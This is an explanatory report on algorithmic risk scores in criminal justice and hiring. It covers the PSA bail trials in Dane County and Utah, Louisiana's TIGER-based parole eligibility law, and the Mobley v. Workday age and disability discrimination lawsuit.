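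Missed rearrests also fell slightly, from 22.4% of all cases to 21.3%. The two kinds of error together fell by 1.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for case characteristics, and found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or within any group defined by race or sex.

This does not rule out a benefit from the PSA. On the raw counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 percentage points fewer errors to between 5 and 6 points more. The paper covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial and presents its results as an illustration of the method, not the final analysis. As of December 2026, Imai's list of publications included no analysis of the full data.

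### The score alone and a language model alone

Judges made the final decision in every case in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well the formula would have done alone. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that past records can show whether software was right to be stricter than a human decision maker, but not whether it was right to be more lenient.

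Among the cases decided without the printout, the formula would have set bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and released 89 people for whom the judge set bail. Outcomes after release are known only for the 195. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the formula would have set bail needlessly more often than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. About 70% of all the people the judge released stayed out of trouble.

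Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, particularly on non-white and male defendants. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for missed court dates and new violent crime. For violent crime, the formula also made significantly more total errors and did not miss significantly fewer people.

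How much this counts against the formula depends on how bad each mistake is. For new arrests, the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. The data don't show clearly which was better for someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad. No weighting the researchers tried clearly favoured the formula.

The problem may also lie more in the threshold than in the scores. Dane County's framework recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. A more lenient framework using the same scores would have produced less needless bail, though it might have missed more rearrests.

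The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the same facts that go into the PSA and told it to act as a Dane County judge, setting cash bail if the risks of flight or crime were "too high" and releasing the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high". This left the threshold entirely to the model. Llama 3 was harsher than the judge, imposing more needless bail and making more errors overall. But it had neither the police account nor the lawyers' statements, and it is far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence of what a language model could do with the full file today. Researchers could test newer models on the same cases without another trial, since they can calculate any system's recommendation afterwards.

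### One judge who saw half the scores

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) criticise the trial for having a single judge decide the cases in both groups. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who gets a printout for only half of the cases may learn to work without it, and might rely on it much more if it came every time. In that case the trial would underestimate the effect of fully adopting the PSA. It could also overestimate the effect, because a judge who sees many high-risk warnings may stop responding to them.

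Raji and Liu simulated several judges using the trial's data. The measured effect on decisions changed by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men, depending on how they distributed the printouts. The simulation relies on assumptions about how judges behave, so it shows only that the design could matter. A better trial would give some judges the score in every case and others in none. It would also include many more judges, because the one judge in the Dane County trial may not be typical.

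### Utah and the triage score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties and had different results. Judges made the first decision on bail from an online file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges, the arresting officer's statement, any criminal record the judge looked up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

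Judges in Utah were much harsher than the formula, unlike the judge in Dane County, who was more lenient than it. Without the PSA, 52.7% of cases ended in cash bail although the formula recommended release. With the PSA, this fell to 46.1%. The share of defendants released rose from about 18% to 24%, too large a change to attribute to chance in a trial of this size. So a score can change decisions noticeably, at least where judges' usual decisions differ greatly from its recommendations.

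Whether these decisions were better depends on what cash bail achieves, and a risk score does not measure that. It predicts what happens if the judge releases someone. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score", which would also predict what happens if the judge does not. They divide defendants into four types:

- "safe" defendants would not be arrested again under either decision;
- "preventable" cases would be arrested again only if released;
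- "hopeless" cases would be arrested again under either decision;
- "backlash" cases would be arrested again only if the judge set cash bail.

Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, but a score could estimate the chances. The figures for two invented defendants show what would happen to 100 people like each of them, none of whom are backlash cases.

| | Like defendant A | Like defendant B |
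|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 70 |
| Preventable | 5 | 25 |
| Hopeless | 45 | 5 |
| Arrested again if released | 50 | 30 |
| Arrested again with cash bail | 45 | 5 |

A court that sets bail above a 40% risk would set it for A and release B. But among 100 people like A, bail reduces new arrests only from 50 to 45, while among 100 people like B it reduces them from 30 to 5. Suppose a new arrest counts as a loss of 1 and setting cash bail as a loss of 0.1. For A, the expected loss is 0.50 with release and 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 with bail, so the court should release him. For B, the expected loss is 0.30 with release and 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 with bail, so the court should set bail.

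The new answer also has a moral problem, because 70 of the 100 people like B would have stayed out of trouble without bail. The framework can include this as regret. If each needless bail adds a penalty of 0.3, the total penalty of bail for B is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the court should release both defendants. In the Utah data, too, the best policy varied greatly with the penalties the researchers assumed. Higher penalties for cash bail favoured decisions made with the PSA, because those were more lenient.

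A defendant who can't pay his bail stays in jail, where by the trial's definition he can't commit a new offence. A triage score might therefore recommend cash bail most strongly for people too poor to pay it, because bail would change their outcomes most. Anyone using the score would have to count that as a harm too.

Estimating these effects also requires assuming that people with the same file who received different decisions were otherwise alike, which is a stronger assumption than in Dane County. The assumption is plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained nearly everything the judges saw, including the officers' statements. It would be much harder to defend where judges meet defendants in person. Imai and colleagues present a framework but have not built a score that a court could use.

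### Studies that favour the algorithm, and some judges who beat it

The case for relying more on algorithms comes largely from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, summarises their study. Kleinberg's team trained a machine-learning model on past bail decisions and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. To deal with selective labels, they used the fact that the court assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. The behaviour of people released by lenient judges therefore indicated how some of the people jailed by stricter ones would have behaved. In the simulation, the model could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. It could do this while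 reducing racial disparities.

The judges in that study released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of a minor offense and treated low-risk people accused of a serious one as dangerous.

These results contradict Dane County's less directly than they seem to. Kleinberg's model was more complex than the PSA, and the simulation used it to decide whom to jail while holding either the number of people jailed or the amount of crime constant. Dane County's formula, by contrast, recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it. Kleinberg's gains were also simulated on the assumption that the court would follow the model. A court that only shows judges a model's advice may gain much less.

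Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation and found that only a minority did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges in this minority seemed to make good use of details that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict future misconduct particularly well.

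Virginia has a longer record of using a risk score, which it introduced in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges used it in sentencing. Judges often departed from the advice. They tended to be more lenient with defendants of certain ages, marital statuses and employment histories, and their departures led to longer sentences for black defendants. In a simulation, always following the advice would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation is weaker evidence than Kleinberg's because it assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. The advice also influenced judges less over the years, while one would expect its influence to grow if they were coming to rely on it.

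Risk scores may have had little effect partly because they are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73 on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In studies of more than 500 people, values for sentencing tools ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Few studies reported calibration, and most of those that checked for racial fairness tested for equal predictive values, which is only one of the measures in the COMPAS dispute.

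Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. An analysis they cite of 22 observational studies found reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Their review mainly covers research up to 2025. The Utah results suggest that their conclusion about modest effects may be too strong where judges are much harsher than the score.

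### Human review as a safeguard

In Dane County, human review protected defendants from the formula. The judge released nearly half of the people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, even after seeing the recommendation. This is a good reason not to let the formula decide alone, but a much weaker reason to show it to the judge, who made about as many mistakes without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no evidence that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at recognising when to overrule it.

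The Utah case shows that human review protects defendants only when the reviewer is more lenient or better informed than the score. Defendants there whom the formula would have released faced a greater risk of detention from the judge than from the formula. Requiring judges to explain any decision harsher than the recommendation might have helped these defendants more than a general right to human review. The Utah defendants also had a human decision maker but no hearing, so a law that requires only a human decision maker would not guarantee a hearing.

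These results do not show that software should decide without a judge, as it does for some prisoners under Louisiana's parole law. People want a human to be responsible for the decision regardless of error rates, and a formula with nine inputs cannot consider any other facts. The results for judges also may not apply to other reviewers. In experiments, recruiters have followed biased advice. Across many fields, the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

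Courts could also change when judges see the score. In two experiments on legal judgments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people who received wrong advice from an AI system judged more accurately if they had given their own verdict first. A court could ask judges to record a provisional decision before seeing the score. This would take little time and leave a record of every case in which the score changed a judge's mind.

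## Louisiana's parole law: a risk score that decides who gets a hearing

Parole lets a prisoner serve the last part of his sentence under supervision outside prison. Since August 2024, Louisiana's parole board has been able to grant it only to prisoners whom a scoring system called TIGER rates as low risk. Prisoners rated moderate or high risk don't get a hearing, and the board can't depart from the rating as judges can with the PSA. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica and Verite News, which investigated the law in 2025, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population.

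### A tool for deciding who needs help

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department developed it with researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU), using a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who created TIGER with the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, told ProPublica that the prisoners most likely to reoffend were supposed to get the most counselling, therapy and job training.

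A moderate or high rating was originally a reason to give someone more help. In 2017 the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, awarded almost $1 million for a project that would use TIGER to plan services for 1,000 people with those ratings. The award also called for an independent evaluation of how well TIGER predicts reoffending.

According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article promoting the university's work, TIGER's developers used 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. The article puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced, but doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of people classified correctly, the old tool did little better than guessing that nobody would return to prison, which would have been right 58% of the time because about 42%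 of released prisoners returned within five years. At 80%, TIGER would still put one person in five in the wrong category, and the figure doesn't show how many of them were rated too high.

TIGER always had uses beyond treatment. The state began using it in parole decisions in 2018, LSU's article lists parole among TIGER's uses, and the university's law students cited low scores when they argued for prisoners' release. Three former board members told ProPublica they didn't object to the score as one factor among many. The 2024 law changed the score's role by allowing the rating alone to block a case.

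### From an advantage to a requirement

Under the old law, a low-risk rating made parole easier to get. A three-member panel normally had to be unanimous, but two votes were enough if the prisoner met a list of conditions that included a low-risk rating. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which shows both the old wording and the new, requires a unanimous vote in every case and makes the conditions compulsory. A prisoner with a moderate rating could previously get ordinary parole by a unanimous vote, but is now ineligible for it.

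The Senate passed the bill 28 to 11, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). The bill mainly affects people who were already in prison, because another law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024.

A prisoner can meet some of the other conditions through effort. He must go three years without a major disciplinary offence, complete 100 hours of pre-release classes if his prison offers them, finish drug treatment if he needs it, and take a course such as literacy or job skills. But if he does all of this and his rating is moderate, he is still excluded. Even with a low rating, he has to persuade every member of the panel.

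### What a prisoner can change

The inputs ProPublica lists are a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana-related convictions and any earlier loss of parole. None of them reflects what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that criminologists call facts such as age at first arrest static risk factors, as distinct from dynamic factors, which can change.

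The score may not be completely fixed. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has requested records for an audit, and its project page, *TIGER Algorithmic Audit*, lists several risk models, including one called "Dynamic Risk Model". The name doesn't establish what that model measures or whether it affects parole. ProPublica also attributes one man's moderate rating partly to rule violations in prison, so misconduct may raise a score even though good conduct apparently can't lower it.

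The board's own documents give prisoners a different impression. *Parole in Louisiana* (2026), a leaflet from the board, says that therapy, rehabilitation and hard work can help them convince the board that they are a low risk. The board's policy, *Parole Decisions* (2024), promises every eligible prisoner "meaningful consideration" and lists the risk assessment last of eight factors. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the statute that contains the low-risk condition, still directs the board to consider a prisoner's conduct and attitude in prison. The board considers these factors only for prisoners who reach it.

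### Two men with moderate ratings

Calvin Alexander is a nearly blind man of about 70 who uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences and had a parole hearing scheduled for September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that his moderate risk rating made him ineligible. He had once violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and parole violations weigh heavily in the score.

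Alonzo Allen had a similar criminal history and the same rating. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and had lost parole twice. Prison staff had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. But he got a hearing in 2021, where the prison's warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes even when they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and he said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him almost four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

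Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong, since many people at moderate risk stay out of trouble. But at his hearing the board could credit him for how he had changed, hear from someone who knew him, and let him respond to the score, while Alexander had none of these chances.

Giving people credit for changing matters more in parole than in bail. A bail judge decides soon after an arrest, when the defendant has had little time to change, while a parole board may decide decades after the crime. A score built from old facts leaves out the years in between. Pearl Wise, a former member of Louisiana's board, told ProPublica that prisoners "deserve that opportunity to show they've changed". The prospect of parole also gives them a reason to behave. Alexander said that people who can do nothing about their scores have lost hope and turned to drugs and violence, though nobody has published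 figures that would test this.

Prisoners need a chance to respond to their risk scores because records contain mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites cases involving other risk tools in which record-keeping errors contributed to parole denials. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court relied partly on the defendant's ability to check the answers behind his score. A Louisiana prisoner who finds an error can't get a parole hearing to raise it unless officials correct the rating first.

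Alexander's health might support an application for medical parole. *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024), another of the board's policies, makes this separate form of parole available to people who are permanently disabled or terminally ill, but the corrections department has to refer them.

### How much of the fall in parole comes from the score

About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some would not be eligible for parole anyway. Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned for the changes, took office in January 2024. ProPublica found that parole fell steeply in his first two years compared with the two years before.

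| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

Part of this drop came from the board's decisions at hearings rather than from TIGER. At the old grant rate, the 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, but they led to only 185. The board approved a much smaller share of prisoners than before, even though most of these hearings took place after the law had excluded people with higher ratings, which might have been expected to raise the share.

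The unanimity rule is one likely reason. Tyrone Charles, a 53-year-old who had been in prison for armed robbery since he was 20, was denied parole in July 2025 even though he won two of the three votes. Landry has also appointed five of the board's seven members, and two of those five voted for parole in only about 21% of their cases. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, gives another explanation, saying that reforms in 2017 made more people eligible, many of them have since left prison, and those who remain are more often serving time for violent or sexual crimes.

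The fall in hearings also has several causes, including the smaller pool and the longer clean record that prisoners now need. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, or about 16 a month. Hearings fell by about 45 a month between the two periods, so the cancellations equal roughly a third of the drop. The true share could be larger, because after the first few months prisoners with moderate ratings would not have had hearings scheduled at all.

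Parole was also falling before the low-risk condition took effect. Even if all 185 releases had happened in Landry's first seven months, the rate would have been 26 a month, down from 36 a month in the previous two years. The score stopped some people from getting a hearing, but the published figures can't show how many of them the board would have released.

### The state's reasons

Landry and the board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, say the changes protect public safety. Landry has complained of a "revolving door" that returns criminals to the streets. Nordyke used the same phrase for the problem TIGER was supposed to solve with services. Prison does stop people from committing crimes outside until their sentences end. But the corrections department's figures suggest that the old board chose fairly well and that its judgement was worth keeping. Of the people it paroled, 22.2% returned to prison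 within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. This doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, because the board picked people it expected to succeed.

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, argued that unrealistic applications were causing delays for the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which makes it less plausible that the board was overloaded. A moderate rating is also weak evidence that an application is unrealistic, as Allen's case illustrates.

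Abbott says the reforms "reflect the will of the citizens of Louisiana". Legislatures have wide authority over parole, and Louisiana's abolished it for most future offenders. But if a state keeps parole for some prisoners and not others, it needs a good reason for where it draws the line.

Another argument for fixed rules, which the officials quoted by ProPublica did not make, is that a rule treats everyone with the same rating alike, whatever the panel thinks of them. Rhett Covington, a corrections official, told LSU that before TIGER his staff had only their experience "and the biases that came along with that". The 2024 law provides little of this benefit, because the board still has full discretion to refuse anyone with a low rating.

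### The objections

Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER can't identify which individuals will reoffend, much as Loomis argued about COMPAS. Board members can't reliably do that by intuition either. But the objection is stronger in Louisiana than in a bail court because nobody is allowed to consider facts about the individual that the score leaves out.

The inputs may also disadvantage black prisoners, who make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prison population. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, points out that people from poor areas have had fewer chances to build a work history, and that police arrest black people for drug offences more often than white people, although both groups use drugs at about the same rate. It is unknown whether TIGER's errors differ by race, as those of COMPAS did in Broward County. The ACLU has posted no results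 from its audit.

The legal scholar Sonja Starr argues that the law may be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that make a sentence harsher after the crime, and the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. The state could reply that parole was always discretionary, and under the board's policy its guidelines create no right to release. But Alexander lost the chance to ask for parole, which is different from being refused it.

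### Courts and legislators since 2024

No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk condition as of December 2026. A New York case suggests how a challenge might proceed, although the prisoners in it did have parole hearings. They argued that their parole board relied on COMPAS scores that penalised them for having been young when they offended. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), in 2019 a court allowed their claims about individual assessment to continue, and in 2021 it let their expert inspect data behind the score.

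Louisiana's legislature amended the parole statute twice in 2025 and left the condition in place. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB 491* (2026), a bill to offer parole to some people serving life, would have repeated the condition and was still in a House committee that June. The cost of the wider changes may eventually put pressure on legislators. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, report a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons.

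### A new use without a new test

The harm done by a rating that is too high depends on what follows from it.

| Use of TIGER | Result of a moderate rating | Cost if the rating is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Planning services | More classes and counselling | Wasted places, some disruption |
| Parole before August 2024 | The panel had to be unanimous | A harder case, which the prisoner could still win |
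| Parole since August 2024 | No hearing | Possibly years more in prison |

Suppose 40 out of 100 people with moderate ratings would reoffend. If the prison offers all 100 a course, it wastes 60 places at worst. But the state gives up any chance of releasing the 60 who would not have reoffended if it refuses all 100 a hearing. The same predictions may be good enough for assigning courses but not for refusing hearings, so the line between "low" and "moderate" needs to be justified again when the purpose changes. There is no public sign that Louisiana reconsidered it.

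The law requires a "validated" instrument, but validation normally checks whether people with higher scores reoffend more often. It can't determine how much risk justifies refusing a hearing, or whether a hearing would reveal something the score misses.

A score can also come to be used for a new purpose without any change in the law. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to plan rehabilitation, and they may override its ratings. *Model Multiplicity* reports cases in which staff lowered a high rating and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still cited the original score to oppose parole.

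Louisiana probably has the records for a proper test. The board used TIGER for six years before the law changed, and it paroled at least some people with moderate ratings, including Allen. The state could compare their rate of return to prison with the rate among people with the same rating who served their full sentences. If far fewer of the parolees returned, either the board was recognising change that TIGER can't measure or supervision was helping, and either would be a reason to give people with moderate ratings a hearing.

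## Mobley v. Workday: anti-discrimination law applied to screening software

Software that screens job applications can keep job seekers from ever reaching the people who could hire them, much as Louisiana's parole law keeps some prisoners from ever reaching the people who could release them. The applicants usually never learn why. In the United States, their main protection is anti-discrimination law, most of which Congress wrote long before employers used such software. The best-known test of how far that law applies to screening software is Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit filed in a federal court in California in February 2023. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does.

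Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and recruitment. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

### A hundred rejections

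Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes his allegations. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the contract job he was already doing there. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

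Mobley argues that the tools learned from biased data and reproduce employers' preferences. He also says that some employers required a personality test on which people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse.

A hundred rejections are suggestive but don't prove much on their own. The 2024 figures work out to about one offer per 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about one in 3,000 people who sent a hundred would get no offer. But the chances are not independent, because a CV that one employer finds weak will probably look weak to the next. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that no person read the application, but a program could have rejected it for a lawful reason, such as a missing licence.

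### The vendor as an employer's agent

Workday first argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers and that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's original complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. In July 2024 she ruled that the new version could go ahead, because the federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. A company acts as an agent when an employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who does the same work.

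At the hearing, the judge asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically black college, and employers who use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

The ruling doesn't cover every software company. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product takes no part in the choice. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools recommend some applicants and reject others, and at this stage the court had to assume that his factual claims were true. If the evidence shows that the tools only apply rules that each employer sets, Workday will look much more like the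 spreadsheet's maker.

Lin dismissed two other parts of the case. She held that Workday doesn't find candidates for employers, so it is not an employment agency. Mobley also had no specific facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, and knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. This left the claims based on disparate impact.

### Unequal results without intent

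Disparate impact gives one aspect of fairness a specification that a court can apply. For race and sex, the main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a case has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a group to do significantly worse.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
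3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a delivery company's program rejects everyone without a driving licence, and this excludes more women than men. The company could easily justify the rule for drivers but would struggle to justify it for office staff. Even for drivers, a woman it rejected might show that the company could instead hire people who agree to get a licence before they start.

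The fairness measures in the COMPAS dispute compare predictions with later events. The first step of a disparate-impact case only compares how often each group passes the screening, so nobody has to know how the rejected applicants would have performed. This avoids the problem of selective labels, but the comparison can't distinguish a biased program from one that correctly measures a real difference in qualifications. The court addresses this in the second step by considering whether the employer's criterion is relevant to the job.

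Age claims follow a weaker version of these rules. When a practice harms older people, an employer can defend it by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and doesn't have to show that no less harmful alternative exists. This matters for Mobley's case because the age claim is the one that thousands of other applicants have joined.

### The four-fifths rule

The law sets no threshold for how unequal the results must be. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 include a rule of thumb that a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The table shows two invented programs that screen the same 400 applicants.

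| | Applicants | Advanced to interview | Selection rate | Ratio to men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, both programs | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women, program A | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| Women, program B | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |

Program A fails and program B passes, although they differ by only five women. With so few applicants, chance could easily produce the gap between the sexes under program B. If program B screened 40,000 people and selected at the same rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the program would still pass with a ratio of 0.83. Under the guidelines, however, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. They also warn against reading much into small numbers.

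A program can pass while treating many people wrongly. One that picked names at random would usually score close to 1 in a large pool, although it ignored everybody's qualifications. Results for broad groups can also hide large differences within them, as they do for this third program:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants advanced | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Black applicants advanced | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
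| Total | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The ratio is exactly 1 between the sexes and between the races, yet black women advance half as often as white women.

In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), a state agency used a written test to decide who could be considered for promotion, and black candidates passed at about 68% of the white rate. The agency then promoted a larger share of its black candidates than of its white ones, and argued that this made up for the test. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law protects each individual's opportunity, so people who had failed the test could still challenge it. Applied to software, this means that balanced final hiring figures don't excuse a biased screening stage.

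An employer that fails the four-fifths test can't set a separate threshold for the disadvantaged group, although a court using COMPAS could in principle do so. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer has to change the criteria for everyone or justify them.

### From one applicant to 15,000

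In May 2025 Lin let Mobley and four other people over 40 invite others to join the age claim. She found that the use of Workday's AI "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was enough of a common policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Her ruling preliminarily certified a collective action, which people have to join individually, and required Mobley to meet only a low standard of proof. Workday objected that employers can switch the AI features on or off and that the group was too large to manage. Lin held that neither was a reason to withhold notice from potential members, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025).

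That July the judge included people assessed by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired. She put off Workday's argument about the products' different algorithms until a later stage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. People aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 were invited to join and had until 7 March 2026 to do so, according to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026). More than 15,000 people joined.

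Workday then argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate-impact claims, a position two federal appeals courts have accepted. The text supports both readings, because the relevant clause prohibits an employer from classifying "his employees" in ways that would deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. Workday pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to add applicants to the law, an attempt that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered them.

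Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. She noted that the Supreme Court has rejected similar reasoning from failed bills (HR Dive, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, has long held that the Act covers applicants, and she found that view persuasive. Her reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since older workers may need its protection most when applying for jobs. But the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and an appeals court could still reverse it.

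### How software can infer age or illness

In the same ruling, Lin dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. She let them file a new complaint, in which they alleged that Workday's tools use breaks in employment, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" as data, and that these often accompany conditions such as cancer.

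On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed this claim to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let the plaintiffs use California's anti-discrimination law for applicants and jobs outside the state, because they say Workday took part in the alleged unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at an earlier hearing she called Workday's argument against this "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country instead. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

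In response to discrimination claims, Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and that it has not trained them to recognise or use traits such as an applicant's age, race or disability. Even if this is entirely true, the tools could still have a disparate impact.

Age is the easiest characteristic to infer. Mobley's CV lists his graduation year as 1995, and someone who finished college that year at 22 would have turned 50 in about 2023. Deleting the date doesn't help much, because a list of jobs going back to the 1990s contains nearly the same information. Developers can't delete the jobs too, since employers have a legitimate interest in experience. The name of a college can also reveal race and, for Morehouse, sex.

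Disability is harder to infer, but a program can disadvantage disabled people without identifying them. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 have an illness that has affected their working lives. Fifty of those 100 have a career gap, as do 90 of the other 900. The employer has rarely hired people with gaps, and a program trained on its past decisions learns to reject everyone with a gap.

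| | Applicants | With a career gap (rejected) | Share who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the illness | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Without it | 900 | 90 | 90% |

Of the 140 rejected people, 90 don't have the illness, so a gap is a poor sign that someone is ill. But people with the illness pass the screening at 56% of the rate of people without it. This can happen even though the program contains no information about health, and even if neither its developer nor the employer has thought about disability.

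A disabled applicant may not need figures like these. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability" unless the criteria are job-related and necessary. This test suits disability better than comparing groups does, because illnesses differ so much that any one may affect only a few applicants. It is still unknown whether Workday's tools give any weight to gaps or leave, and the June ruling only allows the plaintiffs to try to prove that they do.

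### The position in December 2026

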